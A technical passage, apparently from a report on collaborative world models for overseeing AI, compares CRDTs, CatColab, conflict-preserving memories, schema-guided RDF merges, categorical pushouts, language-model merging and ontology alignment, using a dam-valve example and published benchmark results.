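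Bailis and colleagues calculated from measured network delays how fast computers could coordinate on conflicting transactions: at most 12 per second between Virginia and Oregon, and slightly more than two per second across eight regions around the world. That is far too slow for a large online shop but would probably be enough for a world model, since two accepted edits per second make more than 170,000 a day. Checking each edit for consistency could take much longer than the network messages, and a contributor without a connection would have to wait. A shared model could reduce the waiting by coordinating only on edits that can break a rule, and immediately accepting comments, deletions of disputed claims and new measurements in separate records.

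The condition protects only the rules that people have written down, as Bailis and colleagues acknowledge. If nobody had entered the constraint connecting S to R and V, software would accept the merge of S and "not V", and the model would allow unattended operation with a valve that closes too late.

### CatColab

CatColab is a web tool in which several people can build a formal model at the same time, with formal checks layered on top of a CRDT. Its developer, the Topos Institute, applies category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and how they combine. According to Topos Institute's *CatColab*, the aim is for anyone, expert or not, to contribute a piece of understanding, and for the software to join the pieces as automatically as the search for truth allows.

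Users first choose a *logic*, which determines what kinds of thing a model can contain. For example, in the logic for stock-flow diagrams, a model consists of stocks, such as the water in a reservoir, and flows, such as the release through a gate. Users then add declarations of the permitted kinds, with ordinary text between them. CatColab stores the result as a document in Automerge, a CRDT library from the research lab Ink & Switch. According to Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026), the Automerge document is now the authoritative version of each model, a change the developers made to support formatted text.

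Automerge makes everyone's document the same, while a separate library contains the logic and can determine whether the document describes a well-formed model. Topos Institute's *Growing the Topos tech team* (2025) lists this library apart from the software for collaborative editing. Suppose one person deletes the reservoir stock while another draws a new flow out of it. Automerge can merge the two edits, but the document then contains a flow without a source, and only the library has the information to recognise that as an error. Neither Automerge nor the library would catch a wrong closing time for a valve, because a wrong number doesn't make a model ill-formed.

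Separating the layers makes sense given the theorem about invariant confluence. Contributors can keep typing without waiting for each other, but the shared document is sometimes invalid, which is acceptable during drafting. A verifier that approves gate movements should read only versions that have passed the checks, so an oversight system would need a step between the live document and the model in force. CatColab already separates models from the analyses people run on them. One analysis checks whether a model of discrete events can reach certain states from a given starting state, and a safety team could run something similar on each merged version to see whether it can reach an overflow.

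The lower layer can also fail, because the mathematics of CRDTs guarantees convergence only if the software implements it correctly. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.5* (2026) reports a bug related to the text editor that could corrupt Automerge documents so badly that nobody could open them. The Automerge developers fixed it, and CatColab is now better at detecting damaged documents.

CatColab's users can avoid some collisions by keeping their models separate and connecting them at shared variables. A hydrologist could maintain a model of the river and an engineer a model of the dam, and a third person could join the two at the stock of water that appears in both models. All of the tool's logics have supported this since Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026). This approach works well when experts describe different parts of the world, but experts A and B describe the same valve, so joining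 their models wouldn't settle which one is right.

Live editing can even hide a disagreement. Topos Institute's *Declarative Models and Collaborative Modeling* (2024) warns that people who edit a model together, as in Google Docs, may hold different assumptions without realising it. The post proposes recording where each assumption came from, so that a reader can trace any result back to the assumptions behind it. This record would be especially useful for a gatekeeper. If the AI opened a gate and the valley flooded, investigators would want to know who had entered V and on what evidence.

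Ink & Switch's *changing the frame*, from a notebook for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, argues that spreadsheets and ordinary programming languages put few restrictions on what a model can contain, so people working on one together have to rely on disciplined procedures to change it safely. Automerge documents also have few restrictions. With thousands of AI agents editing, it seems better to have software enforce as many restrictions as it can.

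### Designs that keep the conflict as data

Designers can also weaken the shared model's invariant. "The model contains no contradictions" fails the test for invariant confluence, but "the model contains every claim, with its author" passes because the union of two sets of attributed claims is also a set of attributed claims. Several designs from 2026 use this weaker invariant and differ mainly in how they find and handle contradictions.

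*StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) describes a shared memory for AI agents in which a merge is the union of all recorded operations. Each claim has a key, such as "backup valve: closes in time", and a value. After a merge, the software groups the claims by key. If a key that allows only one value has several, it creates a *conflict object* that lists the candidates. When an agent needs the value, a program called a *resolver* can pick a candidate or decline to answer, but it can't change the recorded history. A gatekeeper could therefore decline to use a disputed value that a planning tool accepts, while both work from the same record.

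StateFuse also lets contributors retract a value wherever it occurs, including in copies that have not yet arrived, so an agent that has been offline for a week can't bring back a refuted measurement. But if engineers retract "the valve closes in time" this way and later repair the valve, they can't restore the claim under the same key.

Keeping conflicts visible did not by itself make answers more accurate. Volkov and colleagues used 282 benchmark questions for which the memory contained conflicting facts. StateFuse answered 97.5% correctly, as did a memory that kept only the latest value, which was usually the correct one. Only StateFuse revealed the contradictions, and it did so in every case. When the resolver abstained on close conflicts, accuracy fell to 64.9%, while wrong answers fell only from seven to six.

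The results were different when agents could check facts before acting. In 50 constructed tasks with the same opportunities for checking, agents succeeded every time if their memory kept the conflicts and their resolver was cautious. Agents whose memory kept only one value succeeded in 60% of the tasks and acted confidently on a false belief in the other 40%. The reservoir is more like these tasks than like the benchmark questions, because engineers can test the valve. But a simple list of all the values did as well as StateFuse's conflict objects, so the benefit comes from keeping the disagreement and acting cautiously on it.

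StateFuse detects only rival values under one key, so it would not detect the conflict between S and "not V". The model that Semenov and Aksenov propose could detect it. Each operation records its *premises*, the earlier operations whose effects it relies on. Two operations conflict if one relies on a premise that the other discards. In their example, Alice extends a lunch appointment, assuming the restaurant stays the same, while Bob moves the lunch elsewhere. The edits change different fields, but if Alice marks the location as a premise, using an action called *touch*, Bob's edit conflicts with hers.

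The expert who adds S could touch V in the same way. Another expert's "not V" would then discard the value the first expert relied on, and the software would prompt for a decision. However, it would also prompt for one if the second expert had entered "V is true", because it checks whether V changed, not whether the new value contradicts S. And if the first expert forgets to touch V, the conflict goes unnoticed.

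To resolve a conflict, a contributor creates a new operation that replaces the conflicting ones. If two contributors do this differently at the same time, they create another conflict. Semenov and Aksenov therefore accept that copies may disagree while conflicts remain, and their proof sketch shows convergence only once people have resolved every conflict and stopped adding new edits. They have not yet built software for the general model.

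*MELD* (Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for AI agents that each keep their own memory and send each other claims in ordinary language. The protocol checks the wording of the claims for contradictions. The receiving agent measures how similar in meaning a new claim is to the ones it already has, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and a language model judges whether the new claim contradicts the most similar one. The agent then applies the first of the following rules that fits.

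| Outcome | When it applies | Reservoir example |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The claim is out of date or somebody has already withdrawn it | A valve measurement that the dam authority has overruled |
| Insert | No existing claim has a similarity of at least 0.12 | The first claim about the spillway |
| Conflict | The claim contradicts the best match | "The backup valve closes too late" |
| Merge | The claim has the same content, or a similarity of at least 0.90, and applies in the same context | "The backup valve shuts soon enough" |
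| Relate | The claim is related to an existing one, but none of the other rules fits | The same sentence about a different dam |

When two claims conflict, the agent keeps both and links them as contradictory. In a merge, it keeps the paraphrase and marks it as superseded instead of deleting it. If a similar claim comes from a source with less authority than the existing one, the agent adds only a "relate" link, which prevents a junior source from merging a regulator's record into its own.

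In MELD, only the status of each claim converges. A claim can be active, deprecated, overruled or revoked. Agents exchange status changes as a grow-only set, and the most severe change in the set determines the status. Lovén and colleagues tested this on three machines. They simulated a broken connection by applying a different status change on each side and withholding it from the other, then delivered both changes to every machine in random order. The machines agreed again in all 30 trials, compared with 11 of 30 under a last-writer-wins rule that went by the order in which updates arrived at each machine. This result shows the danger of depending on arrival order. A last-writer-wins register that compares timestamps is itself a CRDT and would have converged every time.

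To test MELD's decisions about content, Lovén and colleagues wrote 104 pairs of claims with known answers. MELD wrongly merged one of the 78 pairs that it should have kept apart, but with so few pairs, the true false-merge rate could be as high as about 7%. MELD found 96% of the contradictions by checking claims with a similarity of at least 0.12, whereas a threshold of 0.90 would have found 23%. On a set of 48 more natural pairs, it found all eight contradictions, but 13 of its 21 alarms were false. For a gatekeeper, false alarms are better than missed contradictions, but people would have to review them.

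The links between claims do not converge. An agent judges each new claim against the claims it has at that moment, so agents that receive the same claims in different orders can end up with different links. One agent's memory might link two claims about the valve as contradictory while another's doesn't, even if both agents agree on every claim's status. MELD also compares claims in pairs, and it usually checks only the best match. It has no formal constraints to reason from, so it can't be relied on to find that R, V and "not S" are jointly inconsistent.

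Lovén and colleagues say that MELD "does not adjudicate truth". If A's and B's claims about the valve contradict each other, both stay active until someone with enough authority overrules one. Every agent then sees the same verdict, whether or not it is correct. To choose between the claims, Lovén and colleagues suggest considering authority first, then which claim is newer, then the weight of evidence, but they call the right order an open question. Under their suggested order, a regulator's old record that the valve closes in time would prevail over an engineer's failed test from this morning.

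## Three-way merging guided by the model's own schema

CRDTs combine edits one at a time as they arrive. Version control systems usually combine whole branches after contributors finish them. A *three-way merge* compares both branches with the base version and reports a conflict only where both have changed the same part of the model in different ways.

Merge tools differ in the parts they compare. Git, the version control system most programmers use, compares files line by line and, as Ink & Switch's *Universal Version Control* points out, can merge only plain text. A tool that reads the model's schema can compare parts that mean something to the experts, such as the closing time of a valve.

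### Why merging by lines fails

A line-based tool finds the lines that all three versions share and then compares what lies between them. *On the Correctness of Software Merge* (Mori and Hashimoto, 2026) illustrates this with a recipe: heat the oil, fry the chicken, add the vegetables. One cook adds soy sauce and seasoning after the chicken, and another replaces the chicken with pork. Both changes fall between the same two shared lines, so Git reports a conflict, although most cooks would combine the two changes.

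Tables are harder to merge. In an example from Topos Institute's *Structure-aware version control via observational bridge types* (2024), two people edit a spreadsheet stored as text, with one row per line. The first adds a row at the bottom, which adds a single line. The second adds a column at the end, which changes every line, and Git reports a conflict at the new row. But the edits meet in only one cell, where the new row crosses the new column. If the rows are valves and the new column holds closing times, the merged table lacks only the new valve's closing time, which somebody can measure.

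Line conflicts are common when AI agents work in parallel. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) replayed the merges of 747 pairs of code changes that agents had proposed independently. The changes conflicted in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent and 41.7% of pairs from different agents.

Merges that succeed but produce a broken result are worse, because nobody gets a warning. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes a shop's software in which one programmer starts keeping copies of recent prices and makes the existing update function delete the copy whenever a price changes. Another programmer, who hasn't seen this change, adds a bulk update that changes only the database. The two edits merge cleanly, and the shop then charges 100 for an item whose price has dropped to 80.

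To study such failures, Xia and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write code that used existing functions while a script changed those functions on another branch. In 97% of 108 runs, the merged code failed tests that each branch had passed alone. A short message describing the other change prevented the failure in 82% of runs, so agents that edit a world model should probably be told about each other's finished changes. The tasks were built to provoke this failure, so the 97% doesn't estimate how often it happens in practice. On tasks from the history of Django, a web framework, only one run in 834 failed this way, perhaps because reviewers had already made the original changes compatible.

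### Merges as pushouts

*A Categorical Theory of Patches* (Mimram and Di Giusto, 2013) uses category theory to define what a merge should produce. Versions of a file are objects, and *patches* are arrows from one version to another. A patch matches each surviving line with its place in the new version and keeps these lines in order. Unmatched old lines are deletions, and unmatched new lines are insertions.

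Let one contributor's patch f lead from the base version O to A, and another's patch g lead from O to B. The correct merge is the *pushout* of f and g, which consists of a version M and two further patches, i₁ from A to M and i₂ from B to M, with two properties:

- Both routes from O to M amount to the same change, so i₁ ∘ f = i₂ ∘ g. (The patch on the right of each ∘ comes first.)
- If another version N also has patches j₁ from A and j₂ from B that satisfy the first condition, exactly one patch u leads from M to N with j₁ = u ∘ i₁ and j₂ = u ∘ i₂.

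The second property means that M contains both contributors' edits and nothing more, because every other candidate is M plus further edits. For example, if the base has the lines ab, and one contributor changes it to accb and the other to abcd, the pushout is accbcd.

Some pairs of patches have no pushout, and Mimram and Di Giusto define such a pair as a conflict. Suppose one contributor turns ab into acb and the other turns it into adb. Both acdb and adcb contain the two edits, but no patch that keeps all four lines can turn one into the other, since it would have to swap c and d. So neither is the most general merge.

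They then enlarge the category until every pair has one. The new objects are files whose lines are only partly ordered. In the example, c and d both come after a and before b, but have no order between them. A contributor can resolve the conflict with an ordinary patch that puts one before the other. If two contributors choose opposite orders, merging their patches creates a cycle in which c precedes d and d precedes c. Their disagreement about how to resolve the conflict is therefore another conflict, as in Semenov and Aksenov's model.

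Mimram and Di Giusto left the software for later work. But *Structured Version Control for Scientific Models* (Lynch, 2023) reports that the version control system Pijul represents conflicts explicitly as part of its state. In a world model, this would let contributors keep working while a dispute is unresolved, provided that the verifier never reads a version with an open conflict.

Two proposals would extend these ideas from text to formal models. Lynch argues that the variables in a scientific model often have no meaningful order, so comparing models line by line is pointless, and that nested formulas don't fit well into database tables. He proposes that generic software could handle any kind of model that forms a *patch category*, meaning that it has an empty starting version, patches that a computer can store, and a fixed way to merge two patches by pushout. Under his main definition,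 if two people each add a valve, the merged model has two valves, even if their descriptions are identical, because nothing shows that they meant the same one.

Kevin Carlson, replying to Lynch, pointed out that the definition requires every patch to be an *epimorphism*, so if two continuations of a patch differ, the overall changes must differ too. Ordinary text edits violate this. After someone inserts a line, a colleague can keep it or replace it with an identical line, and the overall change is the same either way. Lynch suggested giving each part a permanent identifier, but Carlson's quick check indicated that this alone would not be enough.

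The proposal from Topos Institute derives the possible changes from the type of the data. A change to a record, for example, consists of one change for each field. Two diverging changes form two sides of a square, and a merge supplies the other two sides together with evidence that the square closes. A merge is therefore a change between changes. By default, the type of true-or-false values permits no change from one value to the other, so nobody could correct V until a designer had added that change to its type. The post presents this as an advantage because designers could control who may change what. Everyone might be able to read the limit on overflow risk, for example, while only the dam authority could alter it. When the post appeared, Narya, the proof assistant it uses, lacked the feature for declaring such additional changes, so the design could not yet be built there.

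Pushouts have already proved useful in d3j, a Java merge tool by Mori and Hashimoto that compares the grammatical structure of programs. They count a merge as correct if it is grammatical and contains all the insertions and deletions from both branches and no others. In 43,774 merges of files from open-source projects, Git reported no conflict in 31,533, but 40 of those results broke the second condition. d3j reported no conflict in 39,541, and all of those results met both conditions. The test favours d3j, because its designers built it to compute pushouts and also wrote the checker. d3j also needed 32 conflict rules specific to Java, in more than 6,000 lines of code, so a modelling language would need its own rules.

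Human merges often fail this test. Of 2,582 conflicts that programmers had resolved by hand, 711 resolutions were incorrect by Mori and Hashimoto's definition. In the samples they inspected, people had mostly chosen one side or added new code. For a world model, choosing one side may be right. If one branch gives the valve 60 seconds and another gives it 90, the merged model should normally contain the correct figure and drop the other. The pushout is therefore a good standard for edits that software can combine alone, but not for decisions that people have to make.

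### Letting the schema define a conflict

Brown (2026), in *Shape-Aware Three-Way Merge for RDF Knowledge Graphs*, built a merge that uses the schema to separate these two cases. RDF is a web standard that stores facts as *triples* of a subject, a property and a value, such as "backup valve, closing time, 75 seconds". Its schemas can consist of *shapes*, which are constraints written in a language called SHACL. A shape might allow each valve at most one closing time. Brown calls a subject together with a property a *slot*, so the closing time of the backup valve is one slot. The merge has six steps:

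1. Treat the base version G and the branches X and Y as sets of triples. The additions on branch X are the triples in X but not in G, and its removals are those in G but not in X. The same goes for Y.
2. Find the slots that both branches have changed in different ways.
3. For each of these, collect the base values that neither branch removed and the values that either branch added. If there are more of them than the shape allows, the slot is *contended*. It is also contended if the limit is one and one branch deleted the existing value while the other replaced it.
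4. If any slot is contended, write nothing. Show a person the base value, both branches' values and the limit for each contended slot.
5. Otherwise, take all triples from X and Y, except those that either branch removed.
6. Check the result against all the shapes.

The table applies these steps to the backup valve.

| Property | Most values allowed | Base version | First branch | Second branch | Result |
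|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing time | 1 | 75 s | 60 s | 75 s | 60 s |
| Closing time | 1 | 75 s | 60 s | 60 s | 60 s |
| Closing time | 1 | 75 s | 60 s | 90 s | a person decides |
| Closing time | 1 | 75 s | deleted | 60 s | a person decides |
| Responsible engineers | 2 | Ana | Ana, Ben | Ana, Carla | a person decides |
| Inspection dates | no limit | May | May, June | May, July | May, June, July |

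In the fourth row, counting values would not reveal a problem, because 60 seconds is the only value left. But one engineer may have deleted the old figure because the test rig was faulty, and the merge would override that deletion without warning.

If V is a property that can hold only one value, this method also detects the dispute between experts A and B. Like the multi-value register, it misses the merge of S with "not V". The final check could reject that combination only if the shapes included the constraint connecting S to R and V.

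A CRDT always produces a merged state, but Brown accepts that a merge can fail, because silently losing a statement does more damage in a record of what people believe to be true. However, one contended slot blocks the whole merge. If a branch contains both a disputed closing time and an undisputed report that a gate motor has burned out, the verifier will keep approving plans that rely on the motor until someone settles the closing time. Brown leaves merging the undisputed part to future work. An oversight system would need this, or at least a separate way to report failures immediately.

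### Fewer questions, and what they depend on

Brown generated five artificial test cases to compare this method with seven others. Each began with a graph of 200 entities, and a program made 200 random edits on each of two branches. Together the cases contained 33 conflicts visible in the triples and 21 in which the two branches had given the same entity different names. The table covers seven of the eight methods.

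| Method | Questions to people, per case | Visible conflicts found, of 33 | Schema violations in the result, per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema-guided merge | 4–8 | 33 | 0 |
| Overlap rule | 159–182 | 33 | 0 |
| Git, each subject's triples kept together | 41–59 | 23 | 0–3 |
| Git, triples in sorted order | 106–144 | 24 | 0–3 |
| Union of both branches | 0 | 0 | 53–72 |
| Three-way set merge without a schema | 0 | 0 | 3–6 |
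| The incoming branch always wins | 0 | 0 | 0–1 |

The overlap rule, which Brown adapted from an earlier system called Quit Store, generates questions about changes to any entity that both branches have edited. It found the same 33 conflicts as the schema-guided merge but generated 845 questions instead of 33. A reviewer who dealt with a whole entity at once would see fewer than 845, and Quit Store's designers meant the overlaps as material for review, not as a list of contradictions. Across different amounts of overlap between the branches, the rule generated 11 to 32 times as many questions as the schema-guided merge.

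Resolving conflicts in favor of the incoming branch caused almost no violations, but it wrongly dropped 7 to 16 triples per case. No method found any of the 21 naming conflicts. Comparing triples can't reveal that two names refer to the same valve, so finding these conflicts is a task for ontology matching.

The schema-guided merge gets a perfect score by design, as Brown acknowledges, because he derived the correct answers from the same shapes that the method reads. The score is therefore not evidence that the method finds the right conflicts. If the schema is right, though, the comparison does show how much unnecessary work the other methods create.

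He therefore also ran the method with wrong schemas, while a separate list of the intended limits provided the answers. When he removed the limit on one property, the method missed 10 of the 33 conflicts and left 10 violations of the intended limits in the merged graphs, without asking any extra questions. When he made that limit too strict, the method missed no conflicts but asked 278 unnecessary questions. For a gatekeeper, making limits too strict is the safer mistake, so it makes sense to start with one value per property and relax the limit where experts need more. But people who must answer hundreds of unnecessary questions may stop reading them carefully.

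Brown's software reads the schema's limits from the shapes that arrive with the incoming version. This respects the sender's intentions, but it also lets a contributor with an outdated schema change what counts as a conflict. An oversight system should probably use a schema that contributors cannot change along with their data.

Schemas change too, and in another experiment Brown merged the two branches' shapes first, then merged the data under the merged shapes. When one branch had lowered a limit from two values to one, the method correctly reported the new conflict. It missed a change of data type, where one branch required a whole number while the other still entered text. The final check caught this, which is a good reason to accept only merges that pass it.

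For a more realistic test, Brown used a shared database that people and AI agents had been editing for months. In 939 places, a description that should have had one value had acquired extra values. He reconstructed these incidents as merges, and the software asked about all 939. With the one-value limit removed, it asked about none. The original extra values came from repeated writes rather than merges, so the software would not have prevented them at the time. People had also found 105 pairs of names in the database in which both names referred to the same thing. Brown replayed 93 of these pairs, and the merge detected none.

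A further test used 24 small cases whose expected results did not come from any shapes. The merge software could run 23 of them, and it stored the correct facts and history each time. This is the only independent evidence that the software works correctly, and it is limited because each case involved a single slot and the project that built the software also wrote the cases.

The database also gives a rough idea of what contributors disagree about when they write in quick succession. In a sample of 299,000 transactions, Brown found 1,344 cases in which one writer replaced another's value within five minutes. Almost all concerned the status, version or modification time of a work item. If conflicts in a world model follow a similar pattern, fixed rules could settle most of them, and experts could spend their time on claims about valves and sensors.

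### Merging by language model

Instead of asking a person, the software could give both versions to a language model and accept whatever it writes. Khan (2026) tried this in *S-Bus* with GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, running the same prompt twice on each of 45 pairs of conflicting edits in ordinary language. In 66.7% of cases, the two outputs differed substantially, meaning that fewer than 60% of the distinct words in the two outputs appeared in both.

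That measure compares words rather than meaning. "The backup valve closes in time" and "the reserve valve shuts soon enough" mean nearly the same thing but share two of ten distinct words, a score of 20%. "The backup valve closes in time" and "the backup valve never closes in time" contradict each other but score 86%. So Khan's result does not show that the model reached different conclusions two thirds of the time, and it covers only one model, one prompt and one setting for randomness. But it does show that if copies of a world model each run their own merge, they can't be relied on to produce the same result. One copy would have to run the merge and send the result to the others.

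Khan compared this with a simpler procedure that rejects the later of two conflicting edits and has its author read the new version and try again. All 45 retries succeeded, and the typical delay was about half as long. However, when four agents edited one shared document, all 90 runs with retries produced a document that contradicted itself. Without retries, fewer edits survived, and 77 of 90 documents contradicted themselves. A language model judged whether the documents contained contradictions, and Khan did not check its judgements against human ones.

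Researchers have tested stronger models on conflicts in program code, where the programmer's own resolution serves as the correct answer. *Merge-Bench* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) contains 7,938 conflicts in 11 programming languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 2025 models tested, produced the same code as the programmer, apart from formatting and comments, in 52.6% of cases. It wrote something different in 42.1% and left the conflict for a person, as the prompt allowed, in 5.3%. Grok 4 left far more conflicts unresolved, at 47.3%.

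Some of the different answers may have been valid alternatives. But if all of them were wrong, and a wrong merge did twice as much harm as a correct one did good, every model in the 11-language test would have made things worse overall. The harm could easily be more than twice the benefit in a world model that a gatekeeper relies on, because a wrong merge might permit a flood, while a correct one saves an expert some minutes.

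In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, Shen (2026) tested two newer models on 49 Java conflicts that required judgement. GPT-5.4 matched the programmer's resolution in 55% of cases, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 62% of those with a gradable answer. The best conventional tool did so in only 37%, mainly because it often gave no answer. When conventional tools did resolve a conflict, the most accurate of them was right about as often as GPT-5.4. The language models' true rates may be higher, since Shen's automatic judge had rejected about a third of the resolutions that people found acceptable in an earlier check. Stronger models have come out since.

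Better models will probably raise these scores, but a dispute about a valve differs from most conflicts in code. The surrounding program often shows what a programmer intended, but A's and B's versions don't show whether the valve closes in time. A language model with access to the maintenance records might find the answer. Without such evidence it can only guess, and readers could mistake a fluent guess for a resolution.

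Software can at least catch malformed resolutions. Five of the 132 resolutions that Shen graded were not valid Java or declared something twice. The language model acting as judge accepted four of them, but an ordinary program that checked for grammar errors and duplicate declarations caught all five. A merge written by a language model should therefore go through the same schema check as one written by a person, and a person should still decide any contended slot.

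## Ontology merging when contributors use different terms

A merge that compares triples can't recognise that "BV-1" and "backup valve" are two names for one valve, or that two experts use one word for different things. People who build *ontologies* have worked on both problems for more than twenty years. An ontology is a formal vocabulary of classes and relations, with axioms that say how they are connected, such as "every gate is an outlet". Merging two of them takes four steps:

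1. Find correspondences between the vocabularies. A correspondence pairs a class or relation from one ontology with one from the other and states how the two are related, for example that they are equivalent or that the first is narrower. A set of correspondences is an *alignment*.
2. Join the ontologies along the alignment, so that equivalent classes become one class.
3. Run a *reasoner*, a program that derives what follows from the axioms, and look for contradictions and other unwanted consequences.
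4. Repair what the join has broken, and run the reasoner again.

### Joining two vocabularies

*Merging Ontologies Algebraically* (2022) defines the join as a pushout, the construction Mimram and Di Giusto used for patches. In version control, the software can look up the base version, but independently written ontologies may have no common ancestor, so somebody has to build a base from the alignment. This base contains one class for each matched pair, with a translation into each of the two ontologies.

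Suppose a hydrologist's ontology has the classes "outlet" and "gate" and the axiom that every gate is an outlet. An engineer's has "sluice" and "motorised device" and the axiom that every sluice is a motorised device. The alignment equates "gate" with "sluice", so the base has a single class, which translates to "gate" in the hydrologist's ontology and "sluice" in the engineer's. The pushout has the classes outlet, gate (alias sluice) and motorised device, and keeps both axioms. A reasoner can therefore derive that the hydrologist's gate 1 is a motorised device, which neither ontology implied alone.

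The pushout equates only what the alignment equates, and it adds no axioms of its own. With an empty base, it would put the two ontologies side by side, with four classes. The pushout therefore determines the merged ontology once somebody has chosen an alignment, but it doesn't help them choose one.

For larger groups of contributors, the general construction is a *colimit*, which glues together any number of ontologies along any number of correspondences. *Semantic Integration in the Information Flow Framework* (2018) builds the joint vocabulary first, then translates each contributor's axioms into it and combines them. The merged ontology may be virtual, so experts could keep editing their own ontologies while software computes the joint one from them.

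### Two meanings of "closed"

Suppose the backup valve has 90 seconds to close, and experts B and C watched the same test. After 90 seconds the valve was 97% shut and still leaking. B, for whom "closed" means watertight, entered V as false. C, for whom it means at least 95% shut, entered V as true. If a matching program equates the two words, the merged ontology contains these statements:

1. A closed valve is watertight. (B's definition)
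2. A valve that is at least 95% shut is closed. (C's definition)
3. "Closed" in B's sense and "closed" in C's sense are equivalent. (the alignment)
4. After 90 seconds, the backup valve was not watertight. (the test)
5. After 90 seconds, the backup valve was 97% shut. (the test)

Lines 5 and 2 imply that the valve was closed in C's sense. Line 3 then implies that it was closed in B's sense too, so by line 1 it was watertight, which contradicts line 4. The model now implies both V and "not V", although B and C agree about everything they saw.

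Without line 3 the contradiction disappears. "The valve is watertight in time" is false, and "the valve is at least 95% shut in time" is true. A more informative alignment would record B's "closed" as narrower than C's, because a watertight valve is also at least 95% shut, but a valve that is at least 95% shut may not be watertight.

The constraint on S then needs rewriting because it mentions V, which has been split in two. An engineer can calculate whether a small leak matters in a storm, and the answer determines which version S requires. If the leak is harmless, B no longer has grounds to object to unattended operation, though C will still object because of the sensor. If the leak is dangerous, C's "true" was never evidence of safety. Somebody also has to ask A what "closed" means. If A means watertight, A and B really do contradict each other, and changing the vocabulary won't resolve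 that.

Contributors should therefore agree on what their terms mean before they vote or average their estimates. The experts favour V by two to one. Suppose A believes that the valve is watertight in time. If all three voted on "watertight", C, who saw the leak, would join B, and the vote would be two to one against. If they voted on "at least 95% shut", all three would say yes. The original majority matches neither result. Averaging has the same problem. Suppose B had put the chance of a watertight valve at 30% and C had put the chance of a 95% shut valve at 90%. One person could hold both estimates without contradiction, and their mean, 60%, would not be the probability of either event.

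The reasoner could trace the contradiction to line 3 only because both experts had written down their definitions. If one had entered only "closed" and the other only "not closed", the reasoner would have reported the contradiction about V but not its cause.

### Repairing the merged ontology

Together, the five lines above are what Nentidis and colleagues call an explanation of the inconsistency. *Repairing Description Logic Ontologies by Weakening Axioms* (2018) uses the broader term *justification* for a minimal set of axioms that entails a given consequence, which need not be a contradiction.

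Merged ontologies often have several justifications. Suppose an inspection of another valve, the drain valve, adds two lines:

6. The drain valve was not watertight.
7. The drain valve was 96% shut.

Lines 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 form a second justification. Repairing the ontology by deletion means removing at least one line from each justification. A set of lines that does this is a *hitting set*, and it is minimal if leaving out any of its lines would leave a justification intact. This ontology has seven minimal hitting sets: line 1 alone, line 2 alone, line 3 alone, and the four pairs that combine line 4 or 5 with line 6 or 7.

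Preferring fewer deletions rules out the pairs, which is fortunate because each would delete two correct observations, but it doesn't determine which of the three single lines to delete. A reasonable default is to suspect the alignment first, because experts wrote the definitions, while the correspondence may be only a program's estimate.

That default has a serious weakness, because separating two words can make almost any factual dispute disappear. If B and C both meant watertight and one of them had misread the gauge, declaring that they meant different things would restore consistency and hide the error. Before separating two terms, editors should ask for both definitions and for a case, such as the 97% valve, in which the experts agree on the observations but would still use the word differently.

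Deleting line 3 also loses the part that was true. *Axiom weakening* instead replaces an axiom with one that has fewer consequences. Here, line 3 would become "B's 'closed' is narrower than C's". In general, "every X is a Y" becomes weaker if X becomes more specific or Y more general. *Repairing Ontologies via Axiom Weakening* (Troquard, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2017) uses operators that propose such replacements. On real ontologies, this method preserved significantly more of the original knowledge than deleting axioms did.

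A repair that preserves more knowledge isn't necessarily correct. A program might weaken line 2 to "a valve that is at least 96% shut is closed". Both contradictions would remain, since the valves were 97% and 96% shut. This is why the reasoner has to run again after each repair. Raising the threshold to 98% would remove both contradictions, but no expert uses that definition, and the experts needed two words rather than a compromise on one.

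### New relations inside one contributor's vocabulary

An alignment can also do damage without causing a contradiction. Suppose the hydrologist distinguishes gates from spillways (open channels that carry away excess water), while the engineer has only the class "outlet". If a matcher equates both of the hydrologist's classes with "outlet", the merged ontology implies that every spillway is a gate. If the model also says that the AI can shut any gate within two minutes, the verifier may approve a plan that relies on shutting a spillway, which has no moving parts.

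Under the *conservativity principle*, an alignment should let two ontologies work together without creating new relations between classes within either one. Solimando, Jimenez-Ruiz and Guerrini (2017), in *Minimizing conservativity violations in ontology alignments*, developed a method to detect and minimise violations. They count a violation when the merged ontology implies a new "every X is a Y" relation between two named classes from the same original ontology.

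The principle makes most sense if contributors have described their own fields completely, which they sometimes haven't. If the hydrologist forgot to write that a radial gate is a gate, a merge that adds this fact from the engineer's ontology violates the principle but improves the model. It seems best to refer violations to the person who wrote the vocabulary. That person can judge whether every spillway is a gate, and otherwise might never learn that the merge had changed what "spillway" implies.

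### How well software finds correspondences

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared matching programs since 2004. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports on 20 systems. OAEI (2026) planned to release its next results in the autumn, but detailed figures do not seem to be out yet.

The main measures are *precision*, the share of proposed correspondences that are correct, and *recall*, the share of correct correspondences that the program found. On a test that matches 2,744 classes of mouse anatomy with 3,304 classes of human anatomy, the best system, Matcha, had 95% precision and 93% recall. Only four of the 11 systems produced a *coherent* alignment, in which every class can have members. An incoherent merge may force a class such as "gate" to be empty, so that adding any gate to the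 model causes a contradiction. All four systems with coherent alignments were versions of LogMap, a logic-based matcher.

Results were worse on the 21 pairs formed from seven ontologies about organising conferences. These ontologies are small, but their authors divided up the same subject in different ways, as experts contributing to a world model would.

| System | Precision | Recall | Incoherent alignments, of 21 | Conservativity violations |
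|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIN | 62% | 68% | 7 | 111 |
| LogMap | 76% | 56% | 0 | 21 |
| Matcha | 77% | 53% | 9 | 90 |
| Agent-OM | 64% | 59% | 8 | 101 |
| MDMapper | 69% | 50% | 3 | 81 |
| LogMapLt | 68% | 47% | 3 | 97 |
| LSMatch | 83% | 41% | 0 | 2 |

The system with the best recall still missed almost a third of the correct correspondences. LogMap's alignments were all coherent, but about a quarter of its correspondences were wrong, so people who know what the terms mean still need to check an alignment that passes the reasoner's coherence check.

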